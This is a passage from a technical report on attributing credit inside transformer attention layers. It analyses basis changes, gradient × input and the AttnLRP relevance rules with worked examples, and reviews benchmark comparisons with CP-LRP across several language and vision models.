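Applying the same replacement to W_Q and W_K gives different weights for the same model. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that, for almost all weights, the only ways to rewrite an attention layer without changing its function are these changes of basis, the corresponding ones for value and output weights, and reordering the heads. The theorem covers layers without bias terms or rotary encoding.

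A head with two entries per query shows how much credit can move. Let the query be (2, 0), the first key (1, 1) and the second key (0, 0), again ignoring the division by √d_k. The scores are 2 and 0, as before, and the first entry of the query seems to do all the work. Now choose

M = [[1, 3], [0, 1]]

The query becomes (2, 6), the first key (−2, 1), and the second key remains (0, 0).

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
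|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the two entries to the first score | 2 and 0 | −4 and 6 |
| First score | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input, two query entries | 0.42 and 0 | −0.84 and 1.26 |
| Gradient × input, whole query | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The first entry's contribution went from the whole score to a negative amount. Replacing the 3 in M with other numbers can produce any split that sums to 2. A statement such as "dimension 17 of the query caused the match" therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, and nothing in the model's behaviour favours one choice over another. The total credit for the query stays the same, because the changes in the activation and in its derivative cancel in the sum.

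Methods that use only the size of a gradient, without multiplying by the activation or weight, do not have this protection. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied the simplest change of coordinates, which multiplies W_Q by a number c and divides W_K by c. This leaves every prediction the same, but it divides the gradient with respect to W_Q by c and multiplies the gradient with respect to W_K by c. Kim proved that choosing c separately for each head can put the heads in any order of gradient size, provided the gradients are not zero.

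Kim then rescaled trained models and ranked their heads by gradient size. In 66 comparisons on language-understanding tasks, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. The most extreme pruning test used two versions of a film-review classifier that made identical predictions before pruning. Kim removed 22 heads from each version according to its gradient ranking. The two selections differed in four heads, and accuracy after pruning was 50.92% in one version and 94.84% in the other.

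These rescalings were deliberate, and the imbalance in released models is much milder. Factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the query and key weights in the eight public models that Kim examined. The pruning result therefore shows how unreliable gradient size can be, not how far off a typical ranking is. Kim also notes that this kind of rescaling cancels out when an activation is multiplied by its gradient. In the two-token head, doubling the query and halving the keys leaves every gradient × input score unchanged.

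These coordinate changes can also alter lengths and angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that no inner product on query or key space stays the same under all of them. One of its examples is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models with identical outputs. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works, but they object to explaining attention with quantities that can change while attention stays the same.

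They also consider the reply that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. They accept this, but the geometry then describes the weights and the training procedure, so a researcher who wants to generalise has to show that it recurs across training runs. The reply gives researchers grounds to report which query dimensions were active in a given model, but not to treat the division of credit between those dimensions as a fact about what the model computes.

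### How rotary encoding limits the choice

Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which narrows the choice of M considerably. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens:

S_mn = q_m R_{m−n} k_nᵀ / √d_k

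Here m and n are the positions and R_{m−n} is the combined rotation. In the new coordinates, M R_{m−n} M⁻¹ replaces R_{m−n}. The score stays the same for every pair of tokens only if M commutes with all the rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Tran and colleagues proved that this leaves only matrices made of separate 2 × 2 blocks, one for each pair, of the form

[[a, −b], [b, a]]

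with a and b not both zero. Such a block rotates the pair and stretches it equally in all directions. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which considers only rotations, arrives at the same picture of independent rotations in separate planes. For queries with 64 entries, an unrestricted M has 4,096 free numbers and the rotary version has 64. In grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys, a change to those keys also has to suit every head in the group.

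We derive from the result of Tran and colleagues that each rotary pair's contribution to a score is well defined, because M cannot mix pairs and its effects on the query and the key cancel within each pair. The matrix in the example above would no longer be allowed, because it skews the pair. But credit can still move between the two entries of a pair. For example, if the query is (2, 0) and the key is (1, 1) after the rotary step, the entries contribute 2 and 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41) and (0, 1.41), whose entries contribute 0 and 2.

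Rotary encoding also makes the key bias affect the attention weights. The model adds this bias before the rotation, which then turns it by a different angle at each position, so the bias no longer changes all of a query's scores by the same amount. Adding one vector to all the keys after the rotation would still leave the weights unchanged.

### Dividing a product

Even with the coordinates fixed, a score is the product of a query and a key, and it can be divided between them in more than one way. The first score in the example is 2 × 1 = 2, but crediting the query and the key with their full effects of 2 each would give a total of 4.

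We can get shares that sum to 2 by introducing the factors one at a time, starting with both at zero. If the key comes first, the product stays at 0 until we add the query, so the query gets 2 and the key gets nothing. The opposite order gives everything to the key. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result, averages over both orders and gives each factor 1. AttnLRP uses this equal split.

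The equal split depends on starting from zero. If the comparison instead starts from a query of 1 and a key of 0, the product still rises from 0 to 2. Introducing the key first adds 1, and the query then adds another 1. Introducing the query first adds nothing, and the key then adds 2. Averaged over the two orders, the query contributes 0.5 and the key 1.5. This report's own calculation therefore gives the key three times as much credit as the query under the same principle of fairness.

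With three factors, the relevance each one receives also depends on how they are grouped. You et al. take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and split the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. If the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, the factors 2, 3 and 4 receive 6, 6 and 12. If it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one factor to zero lowers the result by 24 under either grouping.

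Attention without a softmax has exactly this structure, because (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. You et al. built small image classifiers in both forms and found that the relevance scores differed even though the function was the same. In ordinary attention, the softmax separates QKᵀ from V and rules out this regrouping. They conjecture that other rearrangements could cause the same problem in ordinary attention, but this experiment did not test that.

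The choice of split matters less when the query and the key come from the same source. Edin and colleagues give an example with an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, so the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Gradient × input credits the input with 360, which again counts the full effect twice, since setting the input to zero changes the product by only 180. Any split that sums to 180 corrects this, because both shares go back to the same input. But when "she" supplies the query and "Marie" supplies the key, the split determines how much of the match is credited to each word.

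### Which quantities are well defined

The table applies two of the changes above to the main candidates for credit. Its entries are derived here for a head without rotary encoding.

| Quantity | Same after adding one vector to all keys? | Same after a change of basis M? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | yes | yes |
| Difference between two scores of one query | yes | yes |
| Single attention score | no | yes |
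| Combined matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ | yes | yes |
| Gradient × input, whole query | yes | yes |
| Gradient × input, whole key | no | yes |
| Gradient × input, one entry of a query | yes | no |
| Effect of a key taken from another prompt | yes | yes |
| Angle between two keys | no | no |

The score is well defined once the model's keys are given, though only its difference from the other scores in the row affects the output. The combined matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ is the same for every choice of M and, apart from any bias terms, determines these scores directly from the token vectors. Yao and colleagues also treat the score and the combined matrix as the meaningful objects. With rotary encoding, they replace the single matrix with a separate matrix, W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ, for each distance between tokens.

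These objects describe a query and a key jointly. They determine how strongly two token vectors match and how much a pair of directions, one in each vector, adds to that match, but not how to divide the match between the query and the key. That division depends on a convention, such as an equal split, and so does the reference against which a method measures the match.

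## How does AttnLRP assign relevance to queries and keys?

AttnLRP gives half of a head's relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the attention scores, except for some relevance that stays in a constant term. Finally, it splits the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key.

When the backward pass reaches an attention layer, every entry of the layer's output has a relevance. The ε-rule propagates this relevance through the layer's last weight matrix to the individual heads. The formulas below start from the relevance of one head's output and omit ε. In the two-token example, the head's output of 0.762 is also the number to explain.

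### The split between attention weights and values

Entry p of a head's output at position i is a sum over tokens, o_ip = Σ_j A_ij v_jp. Achtibat and colleagues divide its relevance among the terms in proportion to their size, as in any linear layer, and then halve each term's share between its two factors:

R(A_ij) = ½ Σ_p (A_ij v_jp / o_ip) · R(o_ip)

R(v_jp) = ½ Σ_i (A_ij v_jp / o_ip) · R(o_ip)

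A weight receives relevance from every entry of the output because it multiplies the whole value vector, and a value receives relevance from every position that attended to it. In the example, the two terms are 0.881 and −0.119, so the first weight and the first value each receive 0.440, and the second weight and the second value each receive −0.060. The weights receive 0.381 in total, and so do the values.

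Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split in two ways. The first uses a Taylor expansion at the actual values of the factors. If f is a product of N factors, multiplying any factor by the derivative of f with respect to that factor gives f. These N terms add up to N · f, so the expansion includes a constant of −(N − 1) · f to bring the total back to f. Dividing that constant equally among the factors leaves each with f/N. For the first term of the example, the weight and value each start with 0.881 and the constant is −0.881, leaving each with 0.440.

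The second derivation is the Shapley calculation from a baseline of zero, which earlier gave a query and a key equal shares. With N factors, the product stays at zero until the last factor is added, so each factor again gets f/N.

A baseline of zero is natural for a product but less so for an attention weight, since the weights in a row always sum to one. If the Shapley calculation starts from equal attention instead, with both weights at 0.5, the weights still receive 0.381 in total, but it is split equally, with 0.190 each. The second weight's relevance is now positive because the head gave the value of −1 less attention than an even split would have. With the zero baseline, which AttnLRP's relevance corresponds to, the same weight has a relevance of −0.060 because any attention to −1 lowers the output. AttnLRP's relevance for a weight therefore measures what the token contributed to the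 head's output, not whether the head gave that token more or less attention than an even split.

### The softmax rule

For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues take the straight line at the actual scores. With the position index i left out, each weight becomes a linear part plus a constant b_j:

A_j = A_j (S_j − Σ_m A_m S_m) + b_j

The derivatives of the softmax determine how much relevance each weight passes to each score. Weight j passes S_j (1 − A_j) · R(A_j) to its own score and −S_m A_m · R(A_j) to the score of any other token m. Adding up everything that arrives at score j gives the rule:

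R(S_j) = S_j · [R(A_j) − A_j Σ_m R(A_m)]

The bracket subtracts a weight's proportional share of the row's total relevance from the weight's own relevance. In the example, the row's total is 0.381 and the first weight is 0.881, so its share is 0.335. Its relevance is 0.440, which is 0.105 more than its share, so the first score receives 2 × 0.105 = 0.210. The second score is zero, so it receives no relevance. The remaining 0.171 stays in the constants.

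When all N scores are zero, a softmax returns 1/N for each. Achtibat and colleagues treat this constant like the bias of a linear layer and assign it a share of the relevance. Earlier rules assigned that share to the scores. Products and normalisation return zero for zero input, so the AttnLRP rules for those steps have no such constant.

This justification covers only part of what the constants absorb. In the example, the constants are 0.671 and 0.329, which are 0.5 from equal attention plus or minus an approximation error of 0.171. Equal attention to values of 1 and −1 produces no output, so the two 0.5 terms cancel. The missing 0.171 is therefore entirely approximation error, and it is subtracted from the relevance that the match between query and key produced.

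The earlier variant of the head, with 2 added to both values, separates the two effects. The weights receive 1.381, but the score still gets only 0.210 of that. The constants absorb the other 1.171, of which 1 comes from equal attention and 0.171 is again the error.

### From the scores to the token vectors

An attention score is a sum of products, S_ij = Σ_r q_ir k_jr / √d_k, so the rule for AV applies here too. Each product receives its proportion of the score's relevance and divides it equally:

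R(q_ir) = ½ Σ_j [q_ir k_jr / (√d_k · S_ij)] · R(S_ij)

R(k_jr) = ½ Σ_i [q_ir k_jr / (√d_k · S_ij)] · R(S_ij)

In the example, the query and the first key receive 0.105 each.

| Activation | Attention frozen | Gradient × input | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query (2) | 0 | 0.420 | 0.105 |
| First key (1) | 0 | 0.420 | 0.105 |
| Second key (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First value (1) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.440 |
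| Second value (−1) | −0.119 | −0.119 | −0.060 |
| Sum | 0.762 | 1.602 | 0.591 |
| Constant at the softmax | – | – | 0.171 |

R(S_ij) contains S_ij as a factor, which cancels the division by S_ij, so a score close to zero does not make the relevances very large. In the earlier example, where contributions of 2 and −2 made up the score, the identity rule gave the entries relevances of about 120,000 in magnitude. With AttnLRP, if such a score is slightly off zero, the query entries get relevances of about −0.105 and 0.105.

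The last step propagates relevance back through W_Q, W_K and W_V with the ε-rule. Each token's vector receives relevance from its query, key and value, plus the relevance that bypassed the attention layer through the skip connection. In the sentence about Marie and Pierre, the feature that marks "Marie" as a woman's name can receive relevance through the key at "Marie", even if the head carries only the name and not that feature.

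This step also removes an ambiguity in the relevance of individual keys, since their relevance changes when a bias adds the same vector to all of them. Suppose a bias of 0.5 raises the two keys to 1.5 and 0.5. Their relevances become 0.157 and −0.052, but the ε-rule assigns 0.052 of the first and all of the second to the bias. The token vectors receive 0.105 and 0, the same as without the bias. For a head without rotary encoding, the relevance of a token vector is therefore better defined than the relevance of the key computed from it.

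### AttnLRP as modified gradient × input

Arras and colleagues proved that software can compute AttnLRP without applying any of these rules explicitly. The software slightly modifies a few operations so that their derivatives change but their outputs stay the same. Ordinary gradient × input then gives the AttnLRP relevances at every layer.

Linear layers need no change. If R_j = g_j z_j at the output, where g_j is the gradient, the chain rule gives the input a gradient of Σ_j w_ij g_j. Multiplying by x_i produces Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j, which is the ε-rule with ε at zero. The softmax needs no change either, since its rule already consists of its derivatives. For a product of a and b, Arras and colleagues split the result into two halves and detach one:

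z = ½ ab + detach(½ ab)

The product's value is still ab, but its derivative with respect to a is now b/2, so a receives half of the relevance. For normalisation, AttnLRP detaches the standard deviation, as in CP-LRP. It rewrites an activation function g(z) as z · detach(g(z)/z), which passes all of its relevance to z.

The gradient form has no denominators, so it needs no ε. When a score is exactly zero, the explicit rule returns zero for every entry of the query, while the gradient form still returns −0.105 and 0.105 for the two entries that cancel.

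Inside a head, AttnLRP closely follows gradient × input, as the table's columns show. It multiplies the values' scores by one half and those of queries and keys by one quarter, because each product halves the relevance, which passes through one product to reach a value and two to reach a query or key. For a given gradient at the head's output, the two methods therefore rank the head's keys in the same order. AttnLRP differs by giving queries and keys less weight relative to values, and by changing the gradient that arrives from later layers, mainly by detaching the standard deviation in normalisation.

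The factors also explain the total relevance. Ali and colleagues found that gradient × input exceeds a head's output by twice the covariance between scores and values. In the example, this covariance is 0.420. With AttnLRP, the values keep half of the output and the scores receive half of the covariance. If the two tokens have values of 1 and 3, the covariance is −0.420, so the query and the first key get −0.105 each. The negative sign is correct because the match directs attention to the smaller value and lowers the output from 2 to 1.238.

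*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the form outside language modelling, to a trained forecasting model. It averages each input's absolute relevance over many samples as a substitute for the average squared gradient.

### What the backward pass costs

One AttnLRP explanation takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass, whatever the length of the text. The drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs the activations of every layer. Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest, which requires a second forward pass. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, according to the documentation of LXT, the AttnLRP software library.

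AttnLRP can still run out of memory. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, Achtibat and colleagues couldn't use it to explain the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at its full context of 4,096 tokens, although they could do so by removing tokens. They also couldn't use FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, because AttnLRP needs access to the attention weights.

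The gradient form is faster than the explicit rules. Arras and colleagues timed their toolbox against an early-2025 version of LXT on 1,000 sentences. The median speed-up was 1.83 to 1.98 times for a small BERT model and 1.54 to 1.61 times for Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the graphics processor. LXT's documentation now describes the explicit version as slow.

### When the softmax saturates

The softmax rule is made of derivatives, so it fails where they vanish. If one weight is close to 1, its relevance is nearly the row's total, and the bracket in the rule is near zero. The table shows the two-token head as its query grows, with figures calculated from the rules above.

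| Query | Output | To the values | To the scores | To the constant | Query and first key, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.122 | 0.118 | 0.005 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.231 | 0.197 | 0.034 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.381 | 0.210 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.493 | 0.033 | 0.460 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.0005 | 0.500 | 0.0002 |

For a weak match, the scores receive nearly all of the half of the relevance assigned to the attention weights, and the constant is negligible. For a query of 10, the constant absorbs half of the output, and the query gets a relevance of only 0.0002, even though setting it to zero would remove the output completely.

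Achtibat and colleagues discuss this problem mainly for the softmax at the end of a classifier, where the constant could absorb all the relevance. They suggest raising the temperature there, dividing the scores by a larger number to make the softmax less extreme. They did not test this, because they always explained the logits and left out the final softmax. They argue that the problem does not arise inside attention, because the equal split still sends relevance to the values, much as in CP-LRP.

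This keeps the explanation from vanishing, but it does not restore relevance to the query and the keys. The values also receive only half the relevance that CP-LRP would give them. If content passes through the values of three consecutive saturated heads, that route keeps an eighth of its original relevance, and the rest goes to the constants. Content that bypasses those heads through the skip connections loses none, so saturation can change how relevance is divided between tokens even when it preserves their order within each head.

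In vision transformers, gradients become noisy as they pass through many layers, so Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule outside the attention module. This variant of the ε-rule gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. It can also be extended to the softmax, but that takes more computation. If speed matters, they recommend bypassing the softmax in standard vision transformers, as CP-LRP does, but queries and keys then receive no relevance.

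### The objection from bracketing

You et al. object that the equal split depends on how a program groups a product. For example, regrouping 2 × 3 × 4 swaps the shares of 2 and 4. The output and all the derivatives stay the same, so the difference comes only from how the program is written. AttnLRP therefore lacks what they call implementation invariance, which requires a method to give equal explanations to programs with equal outputs.

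In attention without a softmax, the relevance assigned to queries, keys and values depends on the order of multiplication. If the program computes (QKᵀ)V, the values receive half of the relevance and the queries and keys a quarter each. If it computes Q(KᵀV), half of the values' relevance moves to the queries, so the queries receive half and the keys and values a quarter each.

You et al. trained such networks on 14 × 14 pixel images of handwritten digits, treating each of the 196 pixels as a token. The two forms shared their weights and classified 85% of the digits correctly. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, where identical scores would give 1. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, gave a correlation of 1.

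Neither form of AttnLRP agreed with leave-one-out; their correlations with it were 0.07 and −0.07. The experiment therefore shows that the scores depend on the program, but gives no reason to prefer either form. Invariance alone was not enough to produce good scores, since integrated gradients is invariant and had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

The softmax rules out this particular regrouping in ordinary attention, but the head can be written in other ways. A program can sum exp(S_j) · v_j over the tokens and then divide by the sum of the exponentials, and the output is still 0.762. Suppose we treat the divisor as a constant, as AttnLRP does in normalisation, and pass relevance through the exponential unchanged, as it does for activation functions. The two scores then receive 0.440 and −0.060 instead of 0.210 and 0, so a score of zero again has relevance. AttnLRP avoids this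 only because it has a separate rule for the softmax as a single operation.

As a remedy, You and colleagues suggest treating a larger part of the attention block as one unit. They compare this to image networks, where merging a normalisation step with the layer before it makes explanations more consistent. But they don't work out a rule for doing this, and they list the lack of a remedy among the paper's limitations.

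The equal split that Achtibat and colleagues derived for products covers any number of factors, so treating 2 × 3 × 4 as one operation gives each factor 8, however the program groups them. A Shapley calculation over the query, the keys as a group, and the values as a group could extend this to a whole head. In the two-token example, the output is zero unless all three are present, so each would receive a third of it, or 0.254. With a query of 10, each would receive 0.333, so saturation would no longer erase the query's share. But this would take up to eight evaluations of every head instead of one backward pass, and the keys' share would still have to be divided among the tokens.

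Later work has mostly kept separate rules for separate operations. Unlike the block-wise proposal, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines one rule for each elementary tensor operation. It argues that this avoids the need for a new rule for every new type of layer, since most layers are built from the same few operations. Regrouping a product can still change the results, because the method follows the operations a program actually performs. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) also has separate rules for the softmax and for the product of weights and values. It rejects the identity rule for the softmax because each weight depends on all the scores.

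*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing LRP methods for transformers break conservation because they ignore positional encoding. This matters especially for queries and keys, since some heads attend to a token, such as the previous word, because of its position. If position receives no relevance, an explanation can't separate a match by position from a match by meaning.

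### The Phi-1.5 demonstration

Achtibat and colleagues present latent attribution as a main advantage of AttnLRP, but they demonstrated it on feed-forward neurons in Phi-1.5, not on queries or keys. Outside the first three layers, the neurons most relevant to the answer "Arctic" were mostly in the middle of the model.

To interpret the neuron for cold in layer 17, they collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most strongly and used AttnLRP to find the words responsible. They also compared the neuron's output weights with the model's vocabulary and found that the neuron raised the scores of words such as "freezing" and "Arctic".

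A feed-forward neuron can receive relevance through the values of later heads, through their queries and keys, or through the skip connections. The demonstration did not separate these routes, and CP-LRP could have scored the same neurons through the values and skip connections alone. The demonstration therefore supports AttnLRP's scores for some internal activations, but not its propagation of relevance through queries and keys, which distinguishes it from methods that freeze attention. In a caption to their image heatmaps, Achtibat and colleagues note that AttnLRP, unlike CP-LRP, can attribute the layers that produce queries and keys, but they leave this to future work.

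## Does passing relevance through queries and keys make explanations more faithful?

On Llama and Mixtral models, AttnLRP explains predictions clearly better than CP-LRP, which works in much the same way but gives queries and keys no relevance. AttnLRP is slightly better on vision transformers. On BERT and GPT-2, two older and smaller families of language models, which method is better depends on the model and the test.

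### The original benchmarks

Achtibat and colleagues ran the removal test on Llama 2-7b. For Wikipedia articles cut to 512 tokens, they explained the model's next-word prediction. For IMDB film reviews, they explained a sentiment classifier they had built by training one extra layer on top of the frozen model. They removed a token by setting its embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, to zero. For the vision transformers (ViT), they blanked out pixels instead.

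Achtibat and colleagues tested Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL differently, using SQuAD v2. This dataset contains questions about short passages in which annotators marked the answer. The score is the share of correctly answered questions for which the most relevant token lies inside the marked answer. They call this plausibility rather than faithfulness because it assumes that the model relied only on the marked words.

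| Model and data | Measure | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7b, Wikipedia | Removal curves | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Llama 2-7b, IMDB | Removal curves | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Top token in answer | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 | Top token in answer | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Removal curves | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| ViT-L-16, ImageNet | Removal curves | 6.97 | 7.17 |
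| ViT-L-32, ImageNet | Removal curves | 5.99 | 6.06 |

AttnLRP has the best score in every row. The gaps on Llama 2 are many times the published margins of error, which are at most 0.13. But the gap on ViT-L-32 is 0.07, hardly larger than the margin of 0.04 on each score.

Both methods use the γ-rule on the vision transformers here. CP-LRP scored 2.53 on ViT-B-16 with the ε-rule that Ali and colleagues proposed. Switching to the γ-rule for linear layers raised the score by 3.53, and switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP raised it by another 0.13.

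In the same benchmark, giving relevance to queries and keys was not enough for a high score, nor was it necessary to beat CP-LRP. Gradient × input gives them relevance, yet it scored 0.18 on Wikipedia and 0.12 on IMDB, not far from random scores. A method by Chefer and colleagues that combines attention weights with their gradients assigns them none, but it scored 9.79 on Wikipedia, well above CP-LRP.

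### How much of the gain comes from attention

AttnLRP and CP-LRP also differ outside attention. The feed-forward layers of Llama 2 and Mixtral are gated, meaning they multiply two signals entry by entry. Mixtral also has routing layers, which use a softmax to decide how much each of several expert sub-networks contributes. CP-LRP treats the gates and routing weights as constants, while AttnLRP passes relevance through them. Ali and colleagues had not discussed such layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by analogy.

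To separate these effects, they started with CP-LRP everywhere and replaced its rules with those of AttnLRP one type of layer at a time.

| Layers using AttnLRP rules | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
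| Attention, gated and routing layers | – | – | 0.96 | – |

The attention rules produced 47% of the total gain on IMDB and 53% on Wikipedia. On Mixtral, which has the most striking result, these rules produced 0.20 of the 0.46 gain, the rules for gated layers 0.08 and those for routing layers 0.18. Flan-T5-XL has neither gated nor routing layers, so its small gain comes from attention alone. Its starting score is 0.90 here and 0.91 in the main comparison. Achtibat and colleagues replaced the rules in only one order, and another order could give different shares.

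In the attention step, AttnLRP assigns relevance to queries and keys and also halves the relevance of the values. The halving alone can change the ranking of tokens, because it doesn't change the relevance passed through the skip connection.

Suppose the query token in the two-token head also contributes 0.6 of its own content through the skip connection. The number to explain is then 0.6 + 0.762 = 1.362.

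| | Token with the query | First attended token | Second attended token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.600 | 0.881 | −0.119 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.545 | −0.060 |
| Values halved, nothing for queries and keys | 0.600 | 0.440 | −0.060 |

CP-LRP ranks the first attended token highest, whereas AttnLRP ranks the token with the query highest. A crude method that halves the values and discards the other half ranks the tokens in the same order as AttnLRP. The ablation doesn't include such a control, so it shows that AttnLRP's attention rules rank tokens better on these models, but not that passing relevance through queries and keys is the reason.

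### Leave-one-out on BERT

You et al., who also raised the objection about how programs group products, compared the two methods on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model. They used versions trained to classify the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and whole film reviews (IMDB). Their main measure was the correlation between relevance and leave-one-out scores. To remove a token, they masked it so no position could attend to it. They also computed removal curves, removing one token at a time on SST and blocks of 16 tokens on IMDB.

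| Data and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Output, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Output, most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
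| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP's correlation is more than twice AttnLRP's, but AttnLRP does slightly better on the removal curves. AttnLRP is better at finding words whose removal hurts the prediction, while CP-LRP is better at finding words that can be removed with little effect. On IMDB, the correlations are nearly equal and CP-LRP does better on the removal curves.

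The rows for leave-one-out may be the most informative. On IMDB, it scored less than half as well on the removal curves as either form of LRP, so a method that reproduced leave-one-out perfectly would score just as poorly. The likely reason is redundancy, since reviewers usually state their verdict several times in a long review.

You et al. then used the CP-LRP rule in some layers and the AttnLRP rule in the others. On SST, switching a single layer to CP-LRP helped most in layer 10, where the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.32. Switching only layer 1 or only layer 12 had no effect. Switching the first six layers together gave a correlation of 0.29, and switching the last six gave 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and late layers, several of which have flatter attention patterns.

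The IMDB results support only part of this conclusion. The best single change was in layer 9, not layer 10, and it raised the correlation only to 0.28. The best combination, at 0.30, used CP-LRP in roughly the first seven to nine layers and AttnLRP in the rest, nearly the reverse of SST. On the same model and reviews, switching only the last two layers worsened the correlation, from 0.25 to 0.20, but improved the removal curves, from 6.36 to 6.67.

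The removal scores on SST also look too unstable to show which method is better. The methods differ by 0.04 overall, but switching the method in just one layer produced scores from 0.74 to 0.93. Using CP-LRP in every layer except the first gave 0.98, and using it in the first layer as well lowered the score to 0.79. The published table has no margins of error.

You et al. also acknowledge that they tested only one standard transformer and that masking may produce inputs unlike the model's training data. They attribute AttnLRP's low correlation on SST to the softmax rule, but CP-LRP also omits the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two rules.

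They divided each set of scores by its sum before computing correlations, which might also have affected the results. A negative sum reverses the sign of every score and therefore of the correlation, while a positive sum leaves the correlation unchanged. AttnLRP leaves some relevance in constants, so its sums are less tied to the output than those of CP-LRP and could turn negative more easily.

### Subject and verb

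Arras and colleagues evaluated explanations without removing tokens. They collected about 28,500 sentences from Wikipedia in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the report on the fires is". They kept only sentences where the model chose the correct verb form, then explained the difference between its logits for the singular and plural forms. Most of the relevance should then fall on the subject.

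Their version of LRP with frozen attention follows the same rules as CP-LRP. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens, and the share of all positive relevance assigned to the subject.

| Model | Top two, attention frozen | Top two, AttnLRP | Relevance on subject, attention frozen | Relevance on subject, AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.208 | 0.260 |
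| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.187 | 0.224 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.367 | 0.318 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.407 | 0.351 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.221 | 0.387 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.241 | 0.364 |

AttnLRP is better on BERT and Llama, and frozen attention is better on GPT-2. ALTI-Logit, which also freezes attention, did better still on GPT-2, with 0.867 and 0.885 for the top two. The comparison is cleanest on BERT and GPT-2 because they have no gated layers, so the attention rules alone explain the difference. Those rules improved the score by about 0.08 on BERT and worsened it by about 0.04 on GPT-2. The larger gain on Llama may come partly from its gated layers.

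Arras and colleagues could not explain why the families differ. One possible reason is the special token that Llama models place at the start of every text, which GPT-2 does not add by default. In the Mount Everest example, Achtibat and colleagues noticed that CP-LRP put strong relevance on this token and AttnLRP did not. Arras and colleagues saw that ALTI-Logit also put strong relevance on it when they looked at five sentences with Llama-3.2-1B.

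The rankings for Llama-3.2-1B fit this idea, because frozen attention often put exactly one token ahead of the subject. Arras and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 if the subject comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. It was 0.533 with frozen attention. Together with the top-two figure of 0.690, this implies that the subject came first in at most 38% of sentences and second in at least 31%. With AttnLRP, the subject came first in at least 67% of sentences.

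If that token is usually the start token, leaving it out of the ranking would remove much of AttnLRP's lead. The same might be true of the SQuAD results for Mixtral, where only the top token counts. These studies did not test this. The start token would not explain the results for BERT, which also adds special tokens but has a smaller gap. It also would not explain the removal curves for Llama 2, where one misplaced token among 512 should make little difference unless the model depends heavily on it.

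An explanation's agreement with the grammatical subject is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than a change in the model's output. The grammar shows which word should decide the verb, but a model can get the verb right for other reasons. The misleading noun between the subject and verb makes lucky guesses less likely, but the model could still use other cues in the sentence.

### Work from 2026

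Researchers were still choosing different rules for attention in 2026. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces failures of language models on realistic benchmarks, uses AttnLRP for its faithfulness even though the method relaxes conservation.

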